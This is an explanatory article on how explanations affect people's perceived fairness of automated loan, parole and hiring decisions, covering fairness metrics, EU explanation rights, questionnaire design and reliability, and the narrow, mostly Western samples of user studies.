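# Explanations and perceived fairness of AI decisions among underrepresented users

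## Automated decisions, explanations and two senses of fairness

Banks, employers and public agencies use software that learns from past cases to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Such a system may score a loan application, rank candidates for a job or flag a benefit claim for checking. Researchers in computer science and the social sciences study whether people find these decisions fair, whether an explanation changes their minds, and whether the answers differ between groups, such as people who are at ease with computers and people who are not.

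A single loan refusal involves most of the factors these studies vary. A woman asks her bank for a loan of €8,000. A model uses earlier customers' records to estimate how likely she is to repay, and a loan officer reads the estimate and turns her down. She is the decision subject, the person a system makes or helps make a decision about. The officer is the person the system assists. Anyone else with an opinion on the case, such as a neighbour or a respondent in an online survey, is an onlooker.

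Experiments have put participants in all three positions, and a result from one position may not hold in another. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked about 160 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. These participants were onlookers, since the predictions were about other people. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 non-experts take the officer's role and grant or deny parole unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a picture of the model's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers scored the fairness of the participants' own decisions, which is different from asking participants whether the system is fair.

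Some studies mix the roles of decision subject and onlooker. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a series of studies with 818 non-experts, using a questionnaire about loan decisions on other people. One item concerns trust in the model to approve or deny a loan "for you", and the next concerns the same trust "for other people in general". For the first item, participants only imagine being the decision subject. A real applicant also cares about outcome favourability, meaning whether the decision gave her what she wanted, so being refused €8,000 gives her a strong motive to see the decision as unfair. An onlooker has no such stake, and the loan officer has a different one because the officer may be held responsible if the loan isn't repaid.

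### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is information a person receives about why a system reached a decision or how the system works in general. The refused applicant might get any of five kinds of explanation.

- **Feature importance** ranks the inputs by how strongly each pushed the result: "Your existing debts counted most against you; your steady job counted slightly in your favour."
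- **A counterfactual** names a change that would have reversed the result: "With €300 less in monthly debt payments, you would have received the loan."
- **A similar case** points to a past customer: "A customer with nearly your income and debts did not repay."
- **Group statistics** place the applicant in a category: "Of past customers with debts as high as yours, 45% did not repay."
- **A global description** covers the model and leaves the applicant out: "The model uses income, debts, years in work and repayment history, and debts weigh most."

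An analyst can read feature importance from the formula of a simple model. Analysts use a tool such as LIME for complicated ones, which alters the inputs of a case and records how the prediction changes. The result is an approximation that can misrepresent the model even when every number in it is correct for the altered cases.

Dodge and colleagues compared four styles that correspond roughly to the first four kinds, which they called input influence, sensitivity, case-based and demographic. They took the styles from an earlier study by Binns and colleagues, in which participants read fictional scenarios. The explanations in that study did not come from a real model and did not concern the same data points, so participants who seemed to prefer one style could have been responding to the scenario instead. Dodge and colleagues removed that problem by generating all four styles automatically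 from a single model.

They also sorted the styles into global ones, which describe how the model works, and local ones, which justify one decision. Their input influence explanation was global, while the feature importance displays that Kaufman and colleagues tested were local, showing how one applicant's values affected one prediction. Two studies of "feature importance" can therefore have shown people different kinds of explanation.

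The style of explanation also affects which problems a reader can notice. The model in Dodge and colleagues was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. It was trained on court records from Broward County, Florida, and gave race a weight of 0.177 against African American defendants, which multiplies their predicted odds of reoffending by about 1.19. A global explanation can display that weight, but for most defendants it is too small to change the prediction. In 23 cases, all close to the model's dividing line, switching the defendant's race reversed the prediction. For such a defendant, the sensitivity explanation included the sentence "Changing this person's race changes the prediction". The case-based explanation showed only that a low percentage of similar cases supported the decision, so readers had to infer the problem themselves.

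Dodge and colleagues review earlier research which found that people understood a system best when explanations were truthful and complete, but performed worse at their task when explanations were longer and more complex. This tradeoff matters a good deal for readers who already find such material hard.

### The legal right to an explanation

In the European Union, the refused applicant can demand an explanation under the bloc's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied this right to an Austrian whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how.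 A counterfactual may be a suitable way to do this, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. These rules can still apply when a loan officer is involved. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under an earlier ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in it, but only where other EU law does not already grant that right. Credit scoring of individuals is on the high-risk list. In July 2026, however, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU passed an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk to 2 December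 2027. Article 86 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. When the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission said in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime. For now, therefore, the applicant has to rely on the GDPR. Even after December 2027, the Act will largely exempt systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly.

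BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, treats an explanation as a means to detect and challenge errors and discrimination. These rights are not meant to make people feel better about a refusal, and by BEUC's standard an explanation that lowers a person's opinion of an unfair system is successful.

### Actual fairness: three metrics and one table

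Whether the opinion is right depends on what "unfair" means. Here, "actual fairness" means how a system scores on a stated fairness metric, so it is always relative to that metric. A fairness metric is a formula that compares the system's outcomes or errors between groups.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply to the bank, and that we know which of them would repay. A real bank never learns this about the people it refuses, so two of the metrics below are harder to compute in practice. Among the women, 40 would repay. The bank approves 30 women, and 24 of them repay. Among the men, 60 would repay. The bank approves 60 men, and 48 of them repay.

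| Metric | Women | Men | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: approval rate among all applicants | 30 of 100 = 30% | 60 of 100 = 60% | No |
| Equal opportunity: approval rate among those who would repay | 24 of 40 = 60% | 48 of 60 = 80% | No |
| Predictive parity: repayment rate among those approved | 24 of 30 = 80% | 48 of 60 = 80% | Yes |

The bank can correctly point to the bottom row, which shows that an approval carries the same risk whether the customer is a man or a woman. In that sense, it has not held women to a laxer or a stricter standard. A woman who would have repaid can just as correctly point to the middle row, which shows that the bank turned away 16 of the 40 women who would have repaid, but only 12 of the 60 men who would have.

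Each metric also has known weaknesses. As Daish and colleagues point out, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving people who do not qualify until the rates match. Equal opportunity avoids this problem but can leave a large gap between the groups' overall approval rates. Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay. The bank fails that test too, because it approved 6 of the 60 women who would not repay (10%) and 12 of the 40 men who would not (30%).

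Could a better model pass all three tests in the table? Not with these applicants. In each group, two products must be equal, because both give the share of all applicants who are approved and then repay:

approval rate × repayment rate among the approved = share who would repay × approval rate among those who would repay

For women, this is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. For men, it is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. If all three metrics were equal across the groups, the remaining term, the share who would repay, would also have to be equal, but it is 40% for women and 60% for men. The only exception is a bank that lends to nobody who would repay.

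If the bank approved 40 women and 32 of them repaid, equal opportunity and predictive parity would both hold at 80%, but approval rates would still be 40% for women and 60% for men. If it approved 60 women to match the men, at most 40 of them could repay, so the repayment rate among approved women would fall to 67% or lower.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, describes two families of definition besides these three statistical formulas. Similarity-based definitions require a system to treat similar individuals alike, and causal definitions concern the effect of an attribute such as sex on the decision. The race-switching check in Dodge and colleagues likewise tests individual cases, and a system can fail it while meeting every definition in the table.

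### Perceived fairness

Perceived fairness is a person's judgement of how fair a decision, procedure or system is. Many researchers divide it into four parts, which concern the outcome, the procedure, respectful treatment and the information given.

There is no reason to expect this judgement to follow any one of the metrics closely. For one thing, the applicant never sees the table. She sees only her own refusal letter, and the 16 refused women who would have repaid get the same letter as the 54 who would not have. She cannot tell what the group rates are from her own case unless the explanation includes them.

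The metrics also leave out things that people care about. All three use only outcomes, so their values are the same whether or not the bank's model has access to the applicant's sex, and whether or not the bank allows appeals. An applicant may consider these differences decisive. The bias items in Kaufman and colleagues' questionnaire include two about inputs: whether the model uses potentially discriminating factors and whether it uses unnecessary ones. A bank can also change what it tells people without changing the model, and Kaufman and colleagues raised trust in a biased model by redesigning the display.

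Even someone who studied the whole table could not settle whether the bank is fair, because it is unfair by two of the rows and fair by the third. Anyone who claims that people judge a system "wrongly" therefore needs to name the metric they are using, and preferably give some reason to think those people would accept it.

### Four senses of "underrepresented"

Underrepresented users are people who are less common in the data, design or user studies of AI systems than among the people those systems affect. Writers use "underrepresented" in at least four overlapping senses.

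A group can be underrepresented in the data used to train a model or in the studies of perceived fairness. If a bank lent mostly to men in the past, its records contain little about how women repay, and the model's estimates for women may be less accurate. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed in 2021, 23 took place in the United States and only one each in China and South Korea. Kenyan farmers who borrow by phone may belong to the majority in their country and still be nearly absent from this research.

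In a third sense, the word describes socially marginalised groups, which have less power or a history of being discriminated against, for example because of race, disability or poverty. These groups may appear often in the data. Daish and colleagues warn that a random draw from the Florida records would over-represent African American defendants, most of whom had reoffended. It is not clear that collecting more such records would help anyone.

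The final group is people with low digital literacy, who struggle to find, use or judge information through digital devices. Low digital literacy is not a proxy for marginalisation, since a retired company director can struggle with an online form that a young migrant completes in minutes. But it does limit who takes part in online research. Dodge and colleagues recruited through Mechanical Turk, and Daish and colleagues through Prolific, a similar website. People who cannot use such a site will not appear in the sample, whatever quotas the researchers set for age, sex or race.

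## How perceived fairness is measured

Many questionnaires about the fairness of AI decisions come from organisational justice, the study of how employees judge their employers. Researchers in that field spent decades working out which rules people expect a decision-maker to follow. In 2001 the management researcher Jason Colquitt turned the rules into a questionnaire that is still among the most widely used. Respondents think of a decision at work and rate how far the decision-maker kept to each rule, from 1 ("to a very small extent") to 5 ("to a very large extent").

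*Adding the "In" to Justice* (Colquitt, Long and colleagues, 2015) sorts the rules into four parts. One item from each part, written for the woman whom the bank refused €8,000, might read as follows.

| Part of perceived fairness | Rules behind it | Sample item for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Outcomes match what people have contributed or earned | To what extent does the decision reflect your ability to repay? |
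| Procedural | Consistency, accuracy, absence of bias, a chance to be heard | To what extent could you give your side before the bank decided? |
| Interpersonal | Respect and propriety | To what extent did the bank treat you politely? |
| Informational | Truthful and adequate justification | To what extent did the bank explain its procedure thoroughly? |

Measuring the parts of perceived fairness separately can be important. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment in Germany and the United States in which participants rated algorithms higher than people for consistency but lower for personableness. Both qualities belong to the procedure, and averaging the two ratings could have completely hidden the difference between algorithms and people.

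Some items also change meaning when they are applied to software instead of managers. A supervisor can be rude, but it is hard to say what politeness would mean for a credit model. Some researchers have therefore redefined the interpersonal part. In Starke and colleagues' version, an automated system is interpersonally fair if it respects privacy and does not use protected data. As a result, "interpersonal fairness" can refer to manners in one paper and data protection in another.

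The meaning of "procedural fairness" also varies by field. Starke and colleagues found that some computer scientists use the term only for the choice of inputs, such as race or income, while social scientists usually include whether decisions are consistent and whether anyone can reverse them.

Colquitt and colleagues themselves point out another gap in the 2001 scale. Its items cover only rules that the decision-maker kept, not rules that the decision-maker broke. An applicant who was treated with indifference and one who was insulted may both give politeness the lowest rating. When Colquitt and colleagues added items on broken rules, such as rude or secretive communication, the scale explained more of the variation in employees' reactions. These items may well be the important ones for people who expect discrimination.

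### From answers to a score

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, gave enough detail to trace how a fairness score was produced. They told 397 participants about a person whose loan application a finance company had refused, and varied how much explanation each participant saw. Participants then rated five statements on informational fairness from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

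Three of the statements adapt items from the workplace scale. One is "The automated decision system explains decision-making procedures thoroughly". The other two are about whether the participant understood the process and had enough information to judge its fairness.

Suppose a participant answers 4, 3, 2, 4 and 2. Her score is the average, 15 ÷ 5 = 3.0, which is close to the study's mean of 3.15. Averaging treats all five statements as equally important and the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Someone who answers 3 every time, perhaps because he has no opinion, also scores 3.0.

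A participant can score high on these items without thinking the loan decision was fair. She can strongly agree that she has enough information to judge the procedure, and then judge it unfair. Schoeffer and colleagues are clear about this, but a reader who sees only the summary "explanations raised perceived fairness" could easily miss it. The participants were also observing someone else's application, so they could only guess at the applicant's needs when rating whether the system "tailors communications to meet the applying individual's needs".

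### Cronbach's alpha

Averaging makes sense only if the answers go together, and the usual check is a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. The variance of an item measures how much people differ in their answers to it, and the total score is the sum of one person's answers. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest, the totals vary more and alpha moves towards 1.

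Schoeffer and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for their five statements, well above the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Five items that each had a variance of 1 would produce this alpha if every pair correlated at 0.57. Their total would have a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.57 = 16.4, and alpha would be 1.25 × (1 − 5/16.4) = 0.87.

A high alpha is much weaker evidence that a scale works than researchers often claim, partly because alpha rises with the number of items. Ten items that correlate at the same 0.57 have an alpha of 0.93, although they are no more closely related than the five were.

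A scale can also have a high alpha when it measures two things. For example, six items might form two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.8 between items in the same block and 0.3 between items in different blocks. The correlations would clearly show two topics, but alpha would still be 0.86.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) measures perceived fairness with six items, which have an alpha of 0.91. One item is about whether the process is fair to job-seekers and another about whether it is fair to the employer. Two more are about whether it will lead to "great hiring decisions" and whether it will make mistakes. A participant who thinks the process suits employers but cheats applicants can score near the middle of the scale, as can one with no strong view. The high alpha suggests that few people gave such mixed answers,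 perhaps because most rated every item according to a general impression of the algorithm, which need not have been about fairness.

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a questionnaire measures. The method groups items by how strongly their answers correlate. In Schoeffer and colleagues' data, the informational fairness statements formed one group and the trustworthiness statements another, although the two scores correlated at 0.67.

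In *How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues adapted an organisational fairness scale to AI chatbots and tested it on 122 Americans. The scale's internal consistency (alpha) was adequate, but all the items behaved like one general measure instead of measuring separate parts of fairness. They suspect that other studies using the same adapted scale have this problem. If so, those studies could offer little support for a claim that an explanation improved procedural fairness without changing distributive fairness.

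Neither check, run on a whole sample, can establish measurement invariance, the property that a questionnaire works the same way in each group.

### One question instead of several

Many researchers ask a single question, such as "How fair is this decision?", instead of using a scale. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, seven asked a single question, 16 adapted an existing scale, and three inferred perceived fairness from which of two systems participants preferred. None used a validated scale with several parts designed for algorithmic decisions. Tolsdorf and colleagues later examined 43 studies from an expanded version of the review and found that 19 used a single question and only one included even a partial validation.

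A single question about fairness takes seconds to answer, is comparatively easy to translate, and lets respondents apply their own idea of fairness instead of the researcher's. These advantages matter in a study of people who find long forms difficult. However, researchers can't tell which idea of fairness each respondent applied. With only one item, they also can't calculate Cronbach's alpha or distinguish careless answers from considered ones.

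Results can also depend on which single question researchers ask, for example if they use trust as a stand-in for fairness. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), participants rated algorithms for fairness, objectivity, trust and support, with one question for each. Some participants read about a hiring algorithm that prioritised historically marginalised candidates. The more liberal these participants were, the more they trusted and supported it, but the researchers reported no such trend in the fairness ratings.

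### Fair to whom?

The word "fair" also doesn't specify to whom. In the earlier example, one of the 30 women whose loans the bank approved might know that it approved 30% of women and 60% of men. If asked whether the decision was fair to her, she might answer 5 out of 5, since she has the money and can repay it. If asked whether the bank treats women fairly, she might answer 2. If asked about the system in general, she might answer 3, or 4 if she thinks it matters most that approved women and men repay equally often.

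She can give all these answers sincerely and without contradicting herself. But a researcher would count her as satisfied after asking only the first question, and as a critic after asking only the second. The choice of question matters most when comparing groups, because members of a group with a history of discrimination may be quicker to think of their group when the question is vague.

Researchers can define "fair" for respondents before they answer. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) mentions a study of recruitment algorithms that gave all 225 respondents the same definition as a common reference point. This makes the answers easier to compare, but researchers learn less about what respondents themselves mean by "fair".

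### A questionnaire from Bangladesh

Almost all existing instruments come from Western countries. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), working in Dhaka, developed a questionnaire for Bangladesh. They started from a literature review and four research questions about awareness of unfairness, harms and benefits, differences between contexts, and the controls that users expect. They tested a draft on 8–10 people for clarity and length, then revised it.

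The questionnaire opens with eleven background questions, including a self-rating of familiarity with technology. Five scenarios follow, covering ride-hailing fares, beauty filters that lighten skin, YouTube advertising, recommendations of learning material, and a language model's answer about family values. In the first, the respondent sees a fare of 320 taka while a friend sees 250 for the same trip, and the app turns out to set prices using personal data. Respondents say whether this is fair "overall", rate how much it harms them personally, and rate how fair it would be if passengers from low-income areas paid less. The items thus separate judgments about the respondent, a group and the system as a whole, which a single question about fairness would combine.

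The plan for reaching people is a strong point. All questions appear in Bangla and English side by side, and the researchers offer paper forms and spoken help to people who have trouble reading. They aim for 450–500 respondents, at least a quarter of them from rural areas.

The questionnaire, however, is still at an early stage. In August 2025, data collection was under way and the small pilot was the only test. Rasel and colleagues report neither Cronbach's alpha nor a factor analysis, and their analysis plan includes neither. Most of the answers are yes/no choices or ratings from 1 to 5, and they give no rule for combining the answers into a score.

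Some of the wording also needs work. Right after the question about the fare, respondents are asked "Why do you think this is unfair?", even if they have just called it fair. Those who called it fair can skip the question or pick the last option, which is that they think it is fair. On one scale in the language model scenario, 1 means "strongly agree", while on most of the others a higher number means more of what the item describes. A tired respondent could easily answer that item backwards.

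So far, the questionnaire can support statements such as "this share of respondents called the fare unfair", but not claims that one group has a higher level of perceived fairness than another. None of its scenarios involves a loan, a job or a benefit, so the answers may not carry over to those decisions.

Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) showed that fuller validation is possible by developing a scale and testing it across three studies. But their scale measures attitudes towards algorithmic decision-making in general, including beliefs about its objectivity, ethicality and performance. Someone with a favourable general attitude can still find a particular refusal unfair.

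### What people do

Researchers can also study people's choices instead of their ratings. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), participants repeatedly chose between two investment models. One treated men and women equally, and the other favoured one gender but earned more on average. In one pair, the fair model returned 50% to everybody, while the biased model returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. The researchers varied the size of the gap from round to round to estimate how much bias people would accept for a higher return.

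Having participants choose between models in an investment game avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, but their choices reflect both what they notice and what they care about. Some participants worked out the bias and avoided it, others looked only at the average return, and others preferred whichever model had favoured people like them. Someone who chooses the biased model may think it unfair but still want the money. Participants also accepted more bias when they invested for themselves than when they invested for a client, so using choices instead of ratings does not remove the "fair to whom" problem. How much researchers can learn about real decisions from such a game depends on whether the returns affect what participants earn.

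When participants play the person making the decision, as in the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, researchers can count how often they overrule the system. But a loan officer may overrule it because she doubts its accuracy rather than its fairness. The opposite error is also likely, because people sometimes follow a computer's advice too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. An officer may accept a recommendation that she would call unfair if asked.

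Appeals and departures are the obvious behaviours to count among decision subjects, but most of the evidence here concerns what people say they would do. Starke and colleagues describe a survey on algorithmic university admissions in which students who thought the outcomes or the procedure fair were less inclined to protest. Whether they would leave the university was linked only to the perceived fairness of the procedure, and their view of its reputation only to the perceived fairness of the outcomes. These differences are a good reason to measure the parts of fairness separately, but saying one would protest is easier than protesting. Esch et al. (2025) also recorded fairness, trust, acceptance and behavioural intentions as separate outcomes in an experiment on AI that allocates resources.

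Whether a person actually appeals a decision or leaves a company depends on her options as well as her opinion. The refused applicant may rate the decision 1 out of 5 and never appeal, because she doesn't know that she can, has no time, or expects to lose. She may stay with the bank because no other lender would take her. Rasel and colleagues cite interviews with financially stressed borrowers in India, who often accepted intrusive data collection by loan apps because they had few alternatives. A company would be wrong to take their continued use as approval. An applicant may also appeal a decision that she considers fair, because an appeal is free and might work.

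A person's fairness rating may be accurate even when their actions don't match it. Gaba and colleagues cite earlier research that found only a weak correlation between self-reported trust and trusting behaviour, and they take this as a sign that the two are different things. That evidence is about trust, but the same is probably true of fairness. A rating is a better guide to a person's judgement, while behaviour is a better guide to what a bank or an agency will see. Behaviour is likely to reveal the least about the judgement of people with the fewest options.

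### What people say in their own words

A rating scale only covers the questions that the researcher thought to ask, so Szafran and Bach added a text box. In July 2021, members of a German online panel rated the fairness of short fictional cases of automated decision-making and then explained their ratings. The researchers sorted 3,697 of these explanations into 23 kinds of reason, under four themes: the human element in decisions, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI and the properties of AI itself. Several of these fit awkwardly into Colquitt's four parts. For example, someone who believes that a human should make the decision would still object if the model were more accurate or the letter more polite.

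Written answers can also reveal differences that ratings miss. Szafran and Bach describe an American study of a simulated job application in which Black and White respondents' ratings differed only slightly. In their written explanations, however, Black respondents more often mentioned what human and algorithmic decision-makers can and cannot do. Even a short comment may help explain a rating. In Schoeffer and colleagues' study, one participant who had seen the fullest explanation objected that the model used gender at all and that nobody had disclosed how much it counted. The explanation ranked gender as the least important factor but did not give its weight.

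Interviews and workshops can reveal more than questionnaires because researchers can ask participants what they mean, and participants can reject a question. Starke and colleagues cite a workshop study in which members of traditionally marginalised groups connected algorithmic unfairness with national debates about ethnic and economic inequality. A questionnaire about one loan decision would not record such a remark. Interviews and workshops also suit people who struggle with written forms, if researchers can reach them.

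A dozen interviews cannot establish how common a view is, especially since researchers usually choose interviewees for their experience and not at random. A finding about "most participants" therefore applies only to the people interviewed. Interviews alone also cannot show that an explanation changed anyone's mind, since there is no comparison group that went without one. Szafran and Bach had a large random sample of the population, which helps with the first problem, but counting written reasons is still risky. A respondent who doesn't mention discrimination may care about it a great deal and have typed only one line. People who write with difficulty will tend to leave fewer reasons to count.

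The results also depend on who codes the answers. In the study by Schoeffer and two co-authors, two of the three coded the comments jointly, so there is no measure of whether they would have agreed independently. In the study by Colquitt and colleagues, four researchers separately coded a sample of 12 transcripts and reached good agreement before dividing the full set among themselves.

Those transcripts came from 100 interviews with 50 executive business students, 38 of them men, about how they would react to fair and unfair supervisors. The students gave "it depends" reactions, in which they weighed the supervisor's intent or the situation, 65 times in the interviews about unfair treatment and 13 times in those about fair treatment. Hostility was also more common when the treatment was unfair. Colquitt and colleagues used these counts only to form hypotheses, which they then tested with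 a questionnaire in a separate field study.

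## Who takes part in the studies and who is missing

Most research on explainable AI, which develops ways to explain what AI systems do, involves no participants. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human feedback" or "user interview". Three researchers scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

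The true share is probably higher, because the search for human testing left out common wordings and would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, found 206 papers with user studies published by July 2022, so 128 cannot be the full number. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Their narrower result, which doesn't depend on the size of the whole field, is that of the 237 relevant papers that used a phrase about human testing, 109 (46%) had not tested the explanation on anyone.

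Even papers that report a test may give little information about the participants. Thirteen of the 128 did not state how many people took part. Many tested college students, and some tested only two or three experts.

### Western samples and general conclusions

Peters and Carman checked 206 papers to see where participants came from and how far researchers generalised. No country or region was given in 99 of them. Among the other 107 papers, 87 (81%) had sampled only people from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries, 11 had mixed samples and nine had only non-WEIRD ones. About 12% of the world's population lives in WEIRD countries. The United States was sampled in 53 papers, India in four and an unspecified part of Africa in one.

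Seventy-five of the 107 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 63 of those 75 had only WEIRD participants. The test was strict, since a single sentence like "users prefer X" was enough, even if the paper was more careful elsewhere. Some of the general conclusions may still be true. But 193 of the 206 papers showed no sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences, and Peters and Carman found no evidence that papers with broad conclusions had more diverse samples.

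Culture may affect which explanations people prefer. In the psychological studies that Peters and Carman cite, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while participants in India, Korea and China more often mentioned norms or circumstances. The refused loan applicant might therefore prefer to hear about the bank's lending rules instead of the model's feature weights. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the 206 papers compared how people respond to the two kinds of explanation.

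Country is also a crude measure. Migrants on benefits and computer science students in Berlin would both count as a Western sample. A later review, *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024), covers more characteristics in 158 user studies from papers published between 2017 and 2022. These studies tested explanations for recommender systems, which suggest films or products, so participants had less at stake than a loan applicant. Researchers reported age in 114 studies, gender in 105, country in 74, education in about 50 and ethnicity in three. Wherever they gave a breakdown by education, most participants had a degree or were studying for one. In another review, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), only 34 of 121 studies reported what participants knew about AI.

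### How online panels select people

Many researchers recruit through paid online panels such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk. People open an account, choose from the studies they qualify for, answer questions on a screen and receive a few dollars electronically. This method is fast. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) recruited 283 participants through Prolific in ten days.

Each of these steps loses people. Someone who cannot read won't get past the invitation. Someone with a poor connection or expensive mobile data may give up on a half-hour survey, and someone who is nervous about online forms may never open an account. Researchers then add conditions of their own, as these recent studies of how people use or judge AI illustrate:

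- fluent English, for *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025);
- a desktop or laptop computer, for *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026);
- at least 100 earlier submissions and a 90% approval rating, for *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026);
- previous experience of using AI, for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026).

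These conditions make sense for these studies. Requiring a record of 100 submissions, for example, keeps out careless participants, but it also keeps out everyone who is new to online research.

This selection can distort comparisons as well as averages. A 75-year-old on Prolific has managed to find the site, register and use it. If she understands an explanation as well as a 25-year-old does, researchers might conclude that age makes no difference, even though the older people who would have struggled never signed up.

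For its *AIMS Survey 2024*, Sentience Institute put the same questions about AI to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and to 1,099 from panels run by Ipsos and other survey companies. It used Prolific's "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. The figures below come from *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, which compares the two samples.

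| Share of participants | Prolific | Ipsos and others |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| Income under $50,000 | 58% | 25% |
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| No experience with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |

On these figures, people on low incomes are over-represented on Prolific, while people with little schooling or little experience of AI are under-represented. The gap in experience may have narrowed since late 2024 as AI use has spread. But the comparison sample also came from online panels, so both samples exclude people who are offline.

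### Two narrow samples from 2026

Researchers who recruit through their own contacts can end up with even narrower samples. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate cancer prediction models that were equally or unequally accurate for two racial groups. They recruited through computer science mailing lists and graduate dormitories at their university, and through LinkedIn groups for data scientists. The average age was 29.9 and nobody was over 42. Eighty of the 85 had a degree or were studying for one. Twelve were Black and four were Hispanic.

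When models trained separately on each group differed in accuracy, these participants tended to rate a final model as fairer if it kept the difference than if it removed it. People from a group with a history of poor medical care might well disagree, and four or even twelve people are too few to show whether they do. Tong and colleagues say the results may not apply to the broader public.

Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and quality checks removed most of the rest. One check excluded participants whose answers to repeated questions differed too much. This removes people who click at random, but also people who found the questions confusing, and their confusion would be useful to know about in a study of explanations.

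*Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi and Solaiman, 2026) surveyed 60 people about a proposed tool that would summarise patients' reviews of doctors and explain its results. Alamoudi and Solaiman offered the survey in Arabic and English but focused "deliberately" on digitally literate people. Of the 60, 95% had a degree, 20% had a doctorate, and 70% reported intermediate or advanced knowledge of AI. Most (82%) expected explanations to increase their trust. One participant wanted the tool to work for "non-technical users, like my mother", but we can't infer from the survey what the mother would want. The researchers plan to recruit less experienced users next.

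### Remedies and their costs

Quotas are the simplest remedy. Researchers decide in advance how many people they need in each category and stop accepting more once it is full. But quotas only correct imbalances in the characteristics they cover, and Prolific's representative option has none for education. A panel with broader quotas costs more. According to a reply in the discussion below the Sentience Institute's write-up, Ipsos costs roughly 40–50% more than Prolific, and data collection takes perhaps twice as long.

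A stronger and more expensive method is to select people at random and help them answer. For a survey about AI in February 2026, Pew Research Center sampled 5,854 members of a randomly selected panel and received 5,119 responses (*Methodology*, 2026). Until 2024 the centre gave tablets and data plans to members without home internet, and it now has a telephone version of the questionnaire (*Americans and AI TOPLINE*, 2026). Three per cent of adults in the survey had heard nothing about AI, and a study that requires experience with AI would exclude them.

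Random selection still yields few members of small groups, so researchers may oversample them, as one US survey of attitudes to AI did with minorities. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and there is money for 1,000 interviews. A simple random sample would include about 100 members of the minority. The researchers instead interview 500 of them and 500 other people. If 40% of the minority and 70% of the others call a system fair, the raw total is 55%, which is too low for the population because the minority is five times too large in the sample. To correct this, the researchers count each minority respondent as 0.2 of a person and everybody else as 1.8:

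0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 70% = 67%

The estimate for the minority now rests on 500 people instead of 100, which gives comparisons between groups more statistical power. The price is a less precise overall figure. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² ÷ (500 × 0.2² + 500 × 1.8²) ≈ 610

The 1,000 interviews therefore estimate the national figure about as precisely as 610 unweighted ones.

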